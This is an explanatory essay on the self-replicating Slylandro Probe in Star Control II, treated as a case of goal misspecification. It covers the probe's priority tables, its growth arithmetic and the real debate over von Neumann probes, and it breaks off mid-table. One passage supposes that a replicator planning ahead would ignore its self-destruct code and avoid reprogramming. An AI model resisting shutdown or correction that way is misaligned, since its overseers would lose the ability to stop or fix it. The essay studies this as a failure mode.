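# The Slylandro Probe in Star Control II: a self-replicating machine with a misprogrammed goal

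## The game, the Slylandro and the probe they bought

The Slylandro Probe is a self-copying spacecraft in *Star Control II*, a science fiction video game that the American studio Toys for Bob made and Accolade published in 1992. In the game, a friendly alien species called the Slylandro buys the probe from interstellar traders and sends it out to explore the galaxy and make peaceful contact with its inhabitants. The Slylandro also change one setting in its program, which causes the probe and its copies to transmit a greeting to the ships they meet and then try to break those ships up for raw material. This is an example of goal misspecification, which means giving a system an objective that differs from what its makers want, so that it does harm by following it.

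### The game

Paul Reiche III and Fred Ford designed *Star Control II* as the sequel to a much simpler game of ship-to-ship combat. The player commands a single powerful starship and tries to free Earth from the Ur-Quan, an alien species that has conquered humanity and most of its allies. The player flies between some 500 stars, lands on planets to collect minerals, fights one-on-one battles in real time, and spends a lot of time in conversation. Hardcore Gaming 101's *Star Control II* compares the exploring and gathering to *Starflight*, an earlier series that Greg Johnson designed. Johnson also wrote dialogue for several of the aliens in *Star Control II*.

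The player learns the Probe's story through conversation. The game has 25 species to talk to, and Reiche drew a flow chart for each one to map what the player might ask and what the species would answer. The player pieces the story together from a hostile encounter, a neighbour who has had the same trouble, and the buyers and sellers, who see the matter differently, because no single scene explains the Probe from beginning to end.

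*Star Control II* came out on DOS in 1992 and on the 3DO console in 1994, according to CRPG Addict's *Game 321* (2019). The 3DO version added about eleven hours of recorded speech, and Reiche and Ford released its source code in 2002. They had regained the rights to the game from its publisher but not the rights to its name, so the open-source edition became *The Ur-Quan Masters*, according to Gamepressure's *Legendary SF Game on Steam for Free. Sequel in Development*. Volunteers have improved it ever since, and the current free edition, *Free Stars: The Ur-Quan Masters*, builds on their work. It came out on Steam in February 2024 under the direction of Pistol Shrimp, the company that Reiche and Ford founded, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Star Control 2 becomes Free Stars*. An official sequel is in development, and Ars Technica's *The combat demo for Free Stars* (2026) reported a free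 public demo of its battles in September 2026.

### Machines that copy themselves

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from materials it finds. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-replicating machines in the 1940s. In the cycle Universe Today describes, someone sends a robotic factory to another star, where it finds an asteroid with the right raw materials and makes more factories. Those travel to further stars and do the same. The main appeal is cost, since the sender pays only for the first machine and the rest are made from asteroid material.

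The idea of a self-replicating probe is much older than the game. Robert Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980) gave it an early technical treatment, when Freitas believed nobody had seriously considered whether it could work. Freitas presented it as an alternative to the flyby probe and the "Bracewell probe". A flyby probe, like the one in the British Daedalus study, passes its target star once at high speed, while a Bracewell probe goes into orbit and waits for someone to talk to. Freitas was interested in contact between civilizations as well as in surveying, and the Slylandro also want contact. More recent engineering work suggests that a small self-replicating probe is feasible in the near future if the first craft carries the microchips and other complex electronics with it, so that it does not have to copy them.

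### From the first attack to Beta Corvi

The Probe's first attack happens before the player controls anything. In the game's backstory, an Ur-Quan offensive stranded a human scientific expedition in the Vela system, where it had found a buried factory of the Precursors, a long-vanished species with very advanced technology. Decades later the colonists got the factory running, and it built most of a starship. Only one person, a prodigy born in the colony, could operate the ship's controls. The ship set out for Earth escorted by the cruiser *Tobermoon*, under the expedition's commander, Captain Burton.

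When they were a few days from Earth, an unknown craft approached. Burton took the *Tobermoon* out to keep it away from the Precursor ship, which could not yet defend itself, and died in the fight. Command passed to the young pilot, who is the player's character. The craft was a malfunctioning probe, but no one learns this until much later.

The fan encyclopedia Ultronomicon remarks that the probe, strangely, only disabled the *Tobermoon* and then left. This fits badly with the later explanation that the probes attack ships for material, since a drifting cruiser would provide a lot of it. The writers may have needed Burton dead and the expedition otherwise intact.

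The player soon meets more of these probes in HyperSpace, the game's faster-than-light realm, where they appear as fast red ships that never stop moving. Each one first transmits a peaceful greeting and describes its mission as peaceful exploration. It then announces that a new behavior has taken priority and that it must break its target into component materials. It attacks immediately, firing bolts of lightning at very short range. No reply makes any difference, at least until the player has learned the right code.

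Anyone who received the greeting would probably take it for a trick. It sounds like something an attacker would say to keep a victim still, and it suggests that a hostile power sent the probes. In *Star Control II*, CRPG Addict (2019) kept notes on every species while playing the game. When the probes were still the only evidence about the Slylandro, he described them as a race "new to the galaxy" that had sent probes everywhere. The guess was sensible but nearly the opposite of the truth, since the Slylandro are one of the oldest species in the setting and have never travelled.

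The player can find the Slylandro with help from the Thraddash, a belligerent species that serves the Ur-Quan, and the Zoq-Fot-Pik, three friendly species who live and travel together. Both groups have run into the probes and worked out at least the general direction they come from. That direction leads to the star Beta Corvi, where the Slylandro live in the clouds of the fourth planet, a gas giant.

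The Slylandro are delighted to have company. They will chat about nearly anything, with one exception that Giant Bomb records: the glowing parts of their bodies, which visitors can see and they cannot, and which turn out to be their reproductive organs. They are also proud owners of a probe, and they have no idea what it has been doing. They have no ships to send after it and no instruments to watch it with, so the news has to come from a visitor. When the captain tells them, they provide a code that makes any probe destroy itself. (The code works so well that Pistol Shrimp left the Probe out when it rebuilt the old game's ships for a prototype of the sequel. In Pistol Shrimp's *Incoming Hyperwave Intercept* the studio told its players that "you broke" the Probe with it.)

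### Why the Slylandro wanted a probe

The way the Slylandro live helps explain why they bought the probe. Their planet, which they call Source, has nearly 300 times the mass of Earth and no surface to stand on. According to Ultronomicon's *Source*, they can live with ease only in a band of atmosphere about 500 kilometers deep. Below it are the Depths, where the rising pressure eventually ruptures the gas bag that keeps them afloat. Above it is Void, where the air is so thin that they become giddy and misbehave, and beyond the atmosphere they die.

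The same conditions rule out technology. Any large tool or weapon the Slylandro build sinks into the Depths under its own weight, so they have no machines or buildings and could never build a spaceship, however clever they were. They cannot keep written records either, so they pass down their history in songs called History Chants.

They are intensely curious about everyone else, though, and they have known better company than they have now. Their chants go back to visits from the Precursors, roughly a quarter of a million years ago. Much later came the Sentient Milieu, an ancient community of species, which kept in touch with them for something like 3,000 years. The Ur-Quan called regularly in those days, around 19,000 years ago, before their history turned them into conquerors. A Slylandro lives for about 19,000 to 26,000 years, so the oldest individuals could remember those visits personally.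 (The conversions rest on planetary data that the designers never meant players to see, and so the exact figures deserve some caution. The order of magnitude is enough here.)

Then the Melnorme, interstellar traders who deal in technology and information, sold the Slylandro a "Remote Self-Replicating Robot Explorer Probe", catalog item 2418-B. The player is also one of their customers. The Slylandro say the Melnorme came only a few hundred rotations of Source before the captain's visit. A rotation takes about fourteen hours, so the sale happened only months earlier.

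A self-replicating probe suited the Slylandro well because they could not go out and meet people or build anything to go in their place. An ordinary probe would have visited a few stars and eventually worn out, and they had no means of repairing or replacing it. A self-replicating probe needed no factory on Source and no supplies, so they had to acquire only one, which would then make copies of itself.

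According to Ultronomicon, the Slylandro saw that the probe could copy itself, so they modified its program to make copying its first priority. The galaxy is large and one probe is slow, and more probes would reach more stars and meet more people sooner. The Slylandro wanted the copies only as a way to have more conversations. But the number they changed ranked copying against the probe's other behaviors, and they set it to 999 when no other behavior had a priority above 5.

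The Slylandro's mistake came from inexperience with machines rather than stupidity. They are articulate and thoughtful, and their plan was sound as far as it went, since it makes sense to let machines multiply first if you want them to do a lot of exploring. But the Slylandro had never owned a machine, so they hadn't developed the feel for how literally a device applies its settings that people get from a lifetime around thermostats and vending machines. They also couldn't test the new setting on a small scale, because the probe worked light years away and they could not follow it.

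### Who is to blame

The Melnorme answer complaints by saying that the customer is misusing the product, and they hold a signed "Waiver of Damages".

They are largely right on the first point, because the Slylandro did change the program and that change caused the attacks. Nothing in the story suggests that a probe with its original settings would have harmed anyone. We do not usually call a table saw defective when a customer removes the guard and loses a finger.

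The comparison with a saw fails because a saw's owner can see the blade, while the Slylandro had only a list of numbers and no way to tell that one of them determined whether the probe explored peacefully or dismantled ships. Only the Melnorme could be expected to understand the program. They sold a self-replicating machine to a people with no technology, and they let the buyers change its priorities with apparently no check against absurd values. The model they supplied also had no recall transmitter. The Melnorme catalog listed a neighboring item that did, number 2419, but it was out of stock, and a careful seller might have waited for the next delivery.

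The waiver is an even weaker defense. At most it settles whether the Slylandro can demand compensation from the Melnorme. The victims are the Thraddash, the Zoq-Fot-Pik, Captain Burton and anybody else who travels through HyperSpace, and none of them signed anything. It is also a little suspicious that the waiver exists. Traders use such waivers routinely, so this one doesn't show that the Melnorme foresaw the disaster, but they had at least considered that the sale might lead to damages.

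The Slylandro and the Melnorme share the blame. The Slylandro made the change that set the probes on other ships, and Ultronomicon calls that change "foolhardy". Giant Bomb describes the harm as unintentional, which is also correct, since people can be reckless without meaning any harm. But the Melnorme were better placed to prevent it. They needed only to lock the setting, cap its value, or explain to the buyers what it did. The story leaves open whether they explained anything at the time of the sale. If they gave a clear warning and the Slylandro ignored it, a good part of the blame would shift back to the Slylandro.

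Once the Slylandro learn what their probe has done, they take responsibility rather than blame the sellers. They give the captain the self-destruct code and start reprogramming the probes that return home.

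## How the priority settings turn a greeting into an attack

The program that the Slylandro have to correct is short, and they recite it to the captain in conversation. Ultronomicon transcribes it as four instructions, which the Probe presumably repeats for as long as it runs:

1. Scan for anything that appears on the target list.
2. If there is no current target, pick one from whatever the scan found, using the target priorities.
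3. If the Probe has arrived at its current target, pick a new behavior, using the behavior priorities.
4. Carry out the current behavior.

The Probe's priorities come from two tables. The target list ranks the things it may approach, and the behavior priorities rank what it may do when it reaches them.

| Priority | Target list | Behavior priorities |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | | Seek replication materials |
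| 5 | Space vessel | Communicate |
| 4 | Transmission source | Record data |
| 3 | Astronomical anomaly | Analyze data |
| 2 | Planet bearing life signature | |
| 1 | Raw replication materials | Move to current target |

The target list uses every number from 1 to 5 once, but the behavior priorities skip 2. The priority for seeking replication materials was probably 2 before the Slylandro changed it, though this is a guess because the recited program doesn't include the old value.

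The exact wording of the dialogue depends on the edition. In *Script Conventions* (2002), a guide for volunteers who edit the open-source game's dialogue, Michael Martin warns that the PC and 3DO scripts differ slightly and that the volunteers' own text matched neither. In *Star Control II facts*, meep-eep, a member of the open-source team, notes that when the probes estimate their own numbers over time, they measure time in a Slylandro unit on the PC and in years on the 3DO. Neither source mentions any disagreement about the priorities.

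### One encounter, step by step

Suppose a probe with no target scans and finds a starship and an asteroid within range. The asteroid counts as raw replication materials, which have a priority of 1, and the starship counts as a space vessel, which has a priority of 5, so the probe picks the starship. It would have made the same choice before the Slylandro changed any settings, because a machine built to make contact should go first to where people are likely to be.

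The probe then flies towards the ship. On each pass through the program it already has a target, so it doesn't pick another, and it hasn't arrived, so it doesn't pick a new behavior. The crew receives the greeting during this approach.

When the probe arrives, the third instruction applies for the first time. Communicating has a priority of 5 and seeking replication materials has 999, so the probe starts seeking materials, and the nearest large supply of refined metal is the ship in front of it. This must be when it announces that a new behavior has taken priority. On the next pass the probe is still at its target, so it picks again and gets the same result. No ordinary reply helps, because nothing the crew can say changes a number in either table.

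The attack depends on both tables. With the same target list and the original behavior priorities, the probe would have flown up to the ship and talked. With the 999 in place but asteroids at the top of the target list, it would have flown to an asteroid and broken it up, harming no one. The Slylandro may well have pictured this second result. But the number they changed affects only what a probe does when it arrives, not where it goes, and the target list was already sending probes to ships.

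The rest of the target list makes the change worse. Raw materials rank last, below four kinds of target that an explorer ought to find interesting but not take apart. A ship that sends a distress call also becomes a transmission source, the second-highest priority on the list. A planet with life also outranks an asteroid, so a probe that reached such a planet should, by the same steps, start treating it as material.

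Contributors to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, have argued about how dangerous that would be. One thinks an atmosphere is enough protection, because the probes have no routine for re-entry and can only approach and discharge their lightning, so people on the ground would just see odd meteors. Another replies that hordes of probes could still ruin an Earthlike planet after dismantling its moons and the local asteroids, because smoke from the probes that burned up would gradually block the sun. Another reply is that the probes would run out of material first. The game provides little evidence either way, since the danger that Ultronomicon describes is to travelers in HyperSpace.

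### What the battles add

The way the Probe fights supports this account of its program. Its makers designed the lightning to break matter into particles the Probe can use, not as a weapon. The Probe also carries defensive missile batteries, but it never fires them in the game. This makes sense if the Probe is processing the ship for replication materials, as it would a rock, since none of its five behaviors is attack or defense.

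However, the missiles are weaker evidence than they seem. Every ship in *Star Control II* has one primary and one secondary function, and the Probe's are its lightning and a device that recharges its battery. That left no slot for missiles, so the designers may have added the explanation about skewed priorities afterwards.

The Probe's recharging device breaks down asteroids to refill the battery that powers its lightning. The Probe also scoops up interstellar hydrogen to fuel its reactors, which is why it never stops moving, but the hydrogen doesn't refill this battery. The battery holds 20 units, each discharge uses 2, and it never recovers by itself. After ten discharges the Probe has to find an asteroid, and one asteroid fills the battery completely. Players who learn to fly the Probe tend to close in, empty the battery and then leave to find another asteroid.

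A probe can recognize an asteroid as useful matter and take it apart in an instant during a battle. It therefore has plenty of harmless material available when it attacks a ship, so scarcity can't explain the attack. The probe attacks because its target list ranks the ship above asteroids, however many there are.

The *Tobermoon*, which a probe disabled and then left, is much harder to explain by the priority settings. Even if the wreck no longer counted as a target, the second instruction should have sent the probe on to the defenseless Precursor ship nearby.

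The best explanation for the scene is an empty battery. A probe that had used its tenth discharge on the *Tobermoon* would have had to find an asteroid before it could do anything more. But its program should then have sent it back, and the expedition still had a few days of travel ahead, so the scene probably doesn't reflect the program at all.

### Would 6 have done the same harm?

If the Probe always does whatever has the highest priority, a setting of 999 has the same effect as a setting of 6, since both are above 5. The much larger number would then serve only to show the player that something has gone wrong.

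This is correct if the probe always acts on the priority with the highest number. But under that rule, the original settings would not have worked. Communicating was set at 5, the highest value, so the probe would have talked to its first target indefinitely. It would never have recorded anything, gathered material or copied itself, although the Melnorme sold it as a self-replicating probe.

The numbers may instead be weights, so that a behavior with a priority of 4 comes up twice as often as one with a priority of 2. The chance of each behavior is then its number divided by the total. If the replication priority was originally 2, the total was 15, and the probe sought replication materials 2 times in 15. Changing that priority to 999 raised the total to 1,012.

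| Behavior | Materials at 2 (a guess) | Materials at 6 | Materials at 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate | 33% | 26% | 0.5% |
| Record data | 27% | 21% | 0.4% |
| Analyze data | 20% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Seek replication materials | 13% | 32% | 98.7% |
| Move to current target | 7% | 5% | 0.1% |

If the priorities are weights, the size of the number matters a great deal. At a value of 6, the probe would have spent about a third of its effort gathering material and still talked to people fairly often, while at 999 it does almost nothing but gather material. The Slylandro's mistake then looks like a mistake about scale.

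If the priorities are weights, however, even a probe with the original settings would have started seeking materials 13% of the time when it was beside a ship. It chooses again on every pass through the program, so the chance of this happening at least once in five passes would be 51%. If ships count as material, the probe was already dangerous when the Melnorme sold it, and nothing in the story suggests that.

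A third possibility is that the priorities set the order of the behaviors, and the probe drops each one after finishing it. The original numbers then describe a sensible visit, in which the probe arrives and talks, records what it learns, analyzes the recording, collects material for a copy and moves on. This is probably the most natural way to read the table, because it gives every entry a purpose. It also makes the Slylandro's change look innocent, since they only moved the collecting from near the end of the visit to the beginning. But a priority of 6 would have done that just as well as 999, so on this reading the objection is right.

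The probes greet every ship they meet, and none of the three readings of the priority numbers explains why. If a probe picks the behavior with the highest number, or uses the numbers as an order, it should attack as soon as it arrives, without a greeting first. If the numbers are weights, about one arrival in 200 should begin with communication. The greeting could be left over from the approach, before the probe has picked a new behavior, but the probe has no instruction to transmit anything then.

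The game's source code can't settle the question, because the four instructions are only dialogue and the game produces probes in a much simpler way. In the code, meep-eep found that each day the player spends in HyperSpace brings a certain chance of a probe appearing at a random spot on the radar screen. The chance starts at 100% and stays there until the player has dealt with some business near Earth. Fred Ford told meep-eep that this was one of the designers' "more heavy-handed attempts to direct the player". The probes suited that purpose, though the designers hadn't invented the Slylandro for it.

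### What the program leaves out

The recited program must be a summary of a longer one. It picks behaviors only on arrival, so it could select "move to current target" only when the probe is already there. It has no rule for when the probe has finished with a target and may look for another. It has a behavior for seeking replication materials but none for building the copy. The four instructions also omit other functions the probes have, such as flying back to their point of origin after ten replications.

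The most serious omission is a definition of "replication materials". Neither table excludes a ship with people in it. A TV Tropes contributor argues that the probes need not have orders to convert everything into raw materials, since "that would be insane". The tables contain no such order, but they contain no prohibition either. A starship is made of the same sort of material as a probe, and that material is already refined.

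The complete program may have protected ships, and the priority of 999 may somehow have outranked that protection. Ultronomicon attributes the Probe's hostility to the skewed priority, which would fully explain it if the protection existed. If it didn't, the original settings only made attacks less likely or delayed them until after a conversation.

### Three repairs

Putting the number back to 2 would fully repair the probe only if the original program had some protection for ships that the Slylandro left out when they recited it. If the probe always acts on the highest number, the change ends the attacks but also ends the copying, because the probe never moves on from communicating. If the numbers are weights, the probe will still sometimes start to dismantle the ship it is talking to. If they set an order, it will talk, record and analyze, then start collecting material with the ship still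 beside it.

Excluding inhabited ships from "materials" would address the harm directly, however the Probe compares its priorities, but the Probe would need to recognize which ships are inhabited. It can apparently detect signs of life, since its target list includes planets that show them. But the Mmrnmhrm, another species in the game, fly a ship with a robotic crew, and a Probe that searched only for living things would treat that ship as scrap. The Probe could instead spare any ship that answers its greeting, but a disabled ship with survivors aboard may be unable to answer. A cautious rule would exclude all ships, inhabited planets, and anything that transmits. The probes would lose very little, because there are so many asteroids.

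This repair would make the probe harmless but useless to the Slylandro. With the 999 still in place, it would fly up to a ship, find nothing it is allowed to collect, and leave to look for an asteroid without having a conversation.

Ranking asteroids above ships on the target list would be worse. There would be fewer attacks, because a probe near an asteroid would ignore any ships in the area, but a probe whose scan found a ship and no asteroid would still fly to the ship and break it up. These attacks would become more common as the probes multiplied and used up the asteroids around them. While the asteroids lasted, the probes would hardly ever visit anybody, so the Slylandro would get almost no news from them.

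The Slylandro need both the exclusion and the old priority number. If the priorities set an order, a probe with both would behave roughly as they expected when they bought it. It would greet a ship, record and analyze what it heard, leave the ship alone, build its copy from a nearby asteroid and move on to the next target.

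## How the probes multiply and how they are stopped

By the time the captain reached Beta Corvi, repairing one probe's settings would have achieved little, because that probe had been copying itself for months and so had its copies. Ultronomicon calls this growth geometric, meaning the number of probes multiplies by the same factor over each equal period.

Suppose each probe needs a fixed time, called a cycle, to find material and build one copy. One probe becomes two after one cycle, four after two and eight after three. After *n* cycles there are 2ⁿ probes, or 1,024 after ten cycles and 1,048,576 after twenty. Most of the growth comes late. After fifteen cycles there are about 33,000 probes, only 3% of the number after twenty.

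### The ten-replication rule

Each probe returns to its point of origin after ten replications, which looks like a limit on growth. How much this slows the growth depends on which replications count toward the ten.

If each probe counts only the copies it has built itself, the rule makes almost no difference. The number of new probes in any cycle equals the number built in the previous ten cycles, because only those are still building copies. The long-run growth factor *x* is therefore the positive solution of *x*¹⁰ = *x*⁹ + *x*⁸ + … + *x* + 1, which is about 1.999, compared with exactly 2 for unlimited copying. The same calculation works for stricter rules.

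| Copies before going home | Long-run growth per cycle | Probes at work after 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.618 | 17,711 |
| 3 | 1.839 | 223,317 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 1,042,432 |
| No limit | 2.000 | 1,048,576 |

A limit of ten copies does so little because most of the probes in a doubling population are young. Half are new, a quarter are one cycle old, and only about one in a thousand has made its tenth copy. Even with a limit of two copies, the number of probes grows by 62% per cycle. Growth stops only if each probe goes home after making one copy, because it has then only replaced itself.

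If a copy instead inherits its parent's count, the growth stops on its own. After the first cycle both probes have a count of 1, after the second all four have a count of 2, and after the tenth all 1,024 have a count of 10 and fly home. Most human cells have a similar restriction, the Hayflick limit, on how many times a line of cells can divide.

Ultronomicon's wording of the rule fits either version, but the rest of the story fits separate counts better. The Slylandro expect probes to come home eventually and plan to use them against those still at large. If copies inherited the count, the Slylandro would only have to wait. The danger in HyperSpace also never fades by itself, however long the player puts off visiting the Slylandro. These details are decent evidence about the story, though the writers may never have worked out the arithmetic.

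The rule also gives a rough idea of how many probes there were. The Slylandro had heard nothing about the attacks, so presumably no probe had come home yet. In that case, unless the first probe was already on its way back, it had made at most ten copies, and there were at most about a thousand probes in all. If the "few hundred rotations" since the sale were 300, about 177 days had passed. If ten cycles fitted into that time, each took about 18 days, and the number of probes would have passed a million within another six months.

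The probes' own estimates of their future numbers don't establish how fast they multiply either, because the PC version gives the time in Drahnasa and the 3DO version gives it in years. meep-eep calculates that one Drahnasa is 3.23 Earth years. If the figures are otherwise the same, the probes multiply more than three times as fast in the 3DO version.

### How the game represents the growth

The game models only the daily chance that a probe appears in HyperSpace, not the number of probes. That chance is 100% in the opening. Otherwise, meep-eep found that it starts at 2% and rises by 2 percentage points every 182 days until it reaches 8%. A day in HyperSpace lasts five seconds of real time, so a player flying there meets a probe about every four minutes at first and about every minute after a year and a half of game time.

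This growth is linear and eventually stops. If the chance had doubled every 182 days, it would have reached 100% within three years. The player has about four years before the Kohr-Ah, a faction of the Ur-Quan, win a civil war and set out to exterminate everyone else. Travel would have been nearly impossible for the last of those years, so the designers had good reason to make the probes multiply more slowly than the story implies. They still wanted the player to deal with them. If the player hasn't found the self-destruct code after seven months, a human commander near Earth starts to worry aloud about the probes.

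### Recall, self-destruction and reprogramming

A recall transmitter would have been the simplest remedy, since the Slylandro could presumably have called every probe home as soon as the captain told them what was happening. But only item 2419 had one, and it was out of stock. The Slylandro could give the captain the self-destruct code, but they could not send it across the galaxy themselves.

The code destroys a probe without a fight, according to Ultronomicon's *List of devices*. This protects the captain's ship well, but it does little for anyone else if the captain has to meet each probe. At the game's highest encounter rate, a captain who never left HyperSpace would meet about 29 probes a year. Destroying a thousand would take about 35 years, even if the probes stopped copying themselves.

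The Slylandro therefore reprogram the probes that come home and send them out again to broadcast the code on a HyperWave hailing frequency. Broadcasting matters because the returned probes would be heavily outnumbered. With separate counts, 1,024 probes would have returned after twenty cycles, while more than a million were still at work and would build another million in the next cycle. Each returned probe would have to destroy about a thousand others per cycle just to hold the number steady. It could hardly do that by hunting them one by one, but it might with a signal that reaches every probe in range. The target list should also draw the faulty probes towards a broadcasting probe, which is both a space vessel and a transmission source.

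The Slylandro reprogram one probe when the captain receives the code, and they report this on the captain's next visit. The chance of meeting a probe then drops by 2 percentage points every 23 days, from 8% to zero in about three months.

The return rule is much more useful for repairing the probes than for limiting their number. After twenty cycles it has reduced the number of probes at work by only 0.6%, but it has brought over a thousand back to the Slylandro, who have no other way of changing a probe's program. The rule was probably meant for delivering reports rather than for repairs, since Giant Bomb describes the probe's mission as exploring and returning with information. It is also a rather slow way to get probes repaired, because none returns until it has made ten copies. If the first probe had returned after making one, the Slylandro could have examined it while only two existed.

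The Slylandro were also lucky that their change didn't affect the rule that sends probes home. That rule can't be an ordinary entry among the behavior priorities, because the entry they set to 999 would have outranked it and no probe would ever have returned. The self-destruct function must also be separate from the priorities, so a probe with an absurd setting still goes home and self-destructs when it receives the code.

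The remedy works only because the probes obey the code. They give enormous priority to seeking materials and none to protecting themselves, and they don't work out that a destroyed probe can't collect anything. A machine that planned ahead to make as many copies as possible would have a reason to ignore the code and to avoid anyone who might reprogram it.

A probe with a broken receiver would survive the broadcast without needing a reason to, while every probe that could receive the code would be destroyed. The survivor might pass the fault on to its copies, and twenty cycles later there could be a million probes again, with the code useless against them. The game leaves this possibility out, and once the chance of meeting a probe reaches zero, it stays there.

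### The argument about real probes

Scientists have argued about the same kind of growth for decades, mainly because it bears on whether other civilizations exist. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) begins with Michael Hart's 1975 estimate that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years, a tiny fraction of the Sun's age of 4.6 billion years.

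Frank Tipler then added self-replication, which answers the objection that nobody could afford a probe for every star. "One need only construct a few probes", Tipler wrote, as quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). Like the Slylandro, Tipler also saw such probes as a means of contact. If all else failed, a probe could build a thousand-mile-wide Coca-Cola sign in orbit to get the other species' attention. We have seen neither a sign nor a probe, and Tipler concluded in the 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist" that there is nobody to send one.

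Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983) that Tipler had underestimated the probes' growth, and that unchecked probes should by now have started to consume most of the galaxy's mass. A thousand-ton probe would need only about 120 doublings to outweigh the Milky Way. Sagan and Newman reasoned that any intelligent species would foresee this, refuse to build such machines, and try to destroy any it found. The absence of probes would then be a sign of prudence, and there could still be many civilizations.

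This reply works only if every species is prudent. David Brin argued in 1983 that a single exception among a vast number of civilizations would be enough to undermine it. Centauri Dreams reports a recent calculation by David Kipping that if probes spread at a tenth of the speed of light, one outbreak for every 240,000 galaxies would have filled half the universe by now.

The Slylandro are fictional, so they aren't evidence about real species, but they are a good example of how the exception might arise. Sagan and Newman's argument assumes that whoever launches a self-replicating machine understands it. The Slylandro meant well, but they had bought a machine they could never have built. The Melnorme, who listed it for sale in a catalog, presumably did understand it.

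The growth is also open to doubt. Self-replicating probes can keep doubling only while unused material is within reach, and after that their travel speed limits their growth. Robert Freitas, who had designed such a probe in 1980, thought both sides of the debate assumed the probes had unrealistic abilities. In his design, a factory of about 443 tons would expand at one site for 500 years before building more probes. More modest probes could exist without any effect we would notice.

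### Limits that a faulty copy can break

Several proposals would let probes copy themselves without overrunning everything. Probes could signal to each other and stop copying at a certain density, such as five per cubic parsec (a parsec is about 3.3 light years), or at a total such as ten million within a century. In 1981 the physicist Gerard O'Neill imagined a version in which each probe turns on a beacon when it reaches a star, and the others send a copy only to stars that have no probe yet. With this rule, probes in a region of some 500 stars, like the one in the game, would stop multiplying at around 500.

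The usual objection is that one faulty copy defeats the scheme. Centauri Dreams notes that copying errors could eventually turn harmless explorers into destructive ones, although a reader of the site doubts that real machines could survive the accumulated errors. Both could happen, but a fault that removes a probe's limit matters more because it can pass to all the probe's descendants, while a fault that stops a probe from copying itself ends with that probe. Sound probes could be programmed to find and destroy the faulty ones, but if the faulty ones had already multiplied, the sound ones might have to multiply to match them.

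A low limit still helps, because fewer copies mean fewer chances of a fault. Suppose one copy in a million loses its limit. With an inherited count of ten, the first probe has 1,023 descendants, and there is about a 0.1% chance that any of them is faulty. With a cap of ten million copies, we would expect about ten faulty ones.

A shortage of parts is harder to get around than a rule in the program. One proposal uses a probe's need for heat on a long voyage. If the heat comes from plutonium and the probe can't make more, it can't equip copies indefinitely, however it is programmed. Complex electronics would impose the same kind of limit if the first probe had to carry the supply for all its descendants. If the Melnorme had packed a hundred spare sets of circuits that the probe couldn't make, there would never have been more than 101 probes, even after the Slylandro set replication to 999.

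## What kind of failure the probe illustrates, and who cites it

A shortage of circuits would have kept the number of probes down, but each of them would still have greeted ships and then attacked them. The attacks came from a difference between what the Slylandro wanted and what they told the probe to do. The case for calling this goal misspecification has four premises:

1. The Slylandro wanted peaceful contact with other species.
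2. Their settings ranked seeking replication materials above everything else the probe could do.
3. The probe followed those settings.
4. The attacks happened because it followed them.

### Did the probe follow its settings?

There is little doubt about what the Slylandro wanted, since they were lonely and CRPG Addict describes them as horrified when they learned what the probe was doing. The table of priorities also shows the ranking clearly, but accounts differ on how the 999 got there. CRPG Addict writes that self-replication "somehow" became the top priority, which sounds like a slip, while Ultronomicon describes a deliberate change. A second look at the table would have caught a slip, but a deliberate change is harder to guard against because the Slylandro would have found the number they meant to enter. The deliberate version is also more plausible, since 999 is a strange number to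 type by accident.

It is less certain that the probe followed its settings, because the priorities don't explain the greeting or the *Tobermoon*'s survival. A contributor to TV Tropes' *WMG / Star Control*, a page of fan theories, blames a bug that makes the probes select ships as communication targets and then switch to mining. But the two tables together produce this behavior without any step going wrong.

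The game's probes did have a real bug. According to Hardcore Gaming 101, the designers meant them to enter star systems, but they never did in the PC or 3DO versions, and *The Ur-Quan Masters* later fixed this. That bug was a failure of the code to do what the designers intended, whereas the Slylandro's probe correctly followed settings that were wrong.

### Is a wrong setting a wrong goal?

Perhaps the Slylandro just made a configuration error, and talk of goals overstates it. If someone sets an oven to 250 degrees instead of 150, they ruin dinner, but we wouldn't normally say they gave the oven the wrong goal.

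An error in the probe's table of behavior priorities is both a configuration error and an error about the goal, because that table is the only part of the recited program that determines what the probe tries to do once it reaches a ship. If the Slylandro had instead entered the wrong thruster calibration, the probe would have missed the ships it was trying to reach.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a system's behavior as consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing some task well. The system needs no internal representation of the goal and no "desire" to pursue it. This definition was written for trained AI systems but works for other machines too, so it answers the objection that the probe is too simple to have goals because it only repeats four instructions and doesn't want anything. For its own examples, the paper also requires a non-trivial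 task and near-optimal performance, which presumably excludes cases like a stone rolling downhill.

By this standard, the probe's goal is hard to identify. The probe is good at finding the most interesting thing within range and taking it apart. Nobody chose this goal, which comes from combining an explorer's target list with a replicator's behavior priorities. The goal can't be making as many copies as possible, because a machine with that goal would go to the nearest asteroid, and the probe flies past asteroids to reach armed ships. It can't be contact either, since the probe tries to destroy whoever it meets. So "the Slylandro misspecified the probe's objective" is more accurate than "the Slylandro gave the probe the goal of replication".

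### The missing rule

Neither table protects ships with people in them. Perhaps that missing rule is the real fault, and the famous number only made it visible.

The objection may well be right about the cause, but the failure is still the same kind. The Slylandro wanted conversations, and they also wanted everyone to survive them, as they would surely have said if asked. A specification that leaves out the second wish differs from what they wanted, just as one with a wrong number does. The objection matters more for deciding who made the mistake, since the Slylandro entered the number but the Melnorme presumably supplied the rest of the program.

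The fourth premise requires the harm to come from the machine carrying out its instructions. Without this requirement, almost any accident with a machine could count as misspecification if a specification has to include everything the owners care about. A probe that rammed a ship because of a broken sensor would not count, because its settings would not have caused the harm.

### How copying replaced contact

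The priority table holds a number for each behavior but doesn't record that the Slylandro wanted copies only for conversations. Once seeking materials outranked communicating, no instruction checked whether the new probes were talking to anybody.

The Slylandro's reasoning was closer to right than the result suggests. Suppose a probe takes material only from asteroids, never has to return home, and can either build one copy of itself or hold one conversation per cycle. The Slylandro count the conversations after 20 cycles. If every probe copies itself for the first *k* cycles and talks for the rest, the total is 2ᵏ × (20 − *k*) conversations.

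| Cycles spent copying | Cycles spent talking | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
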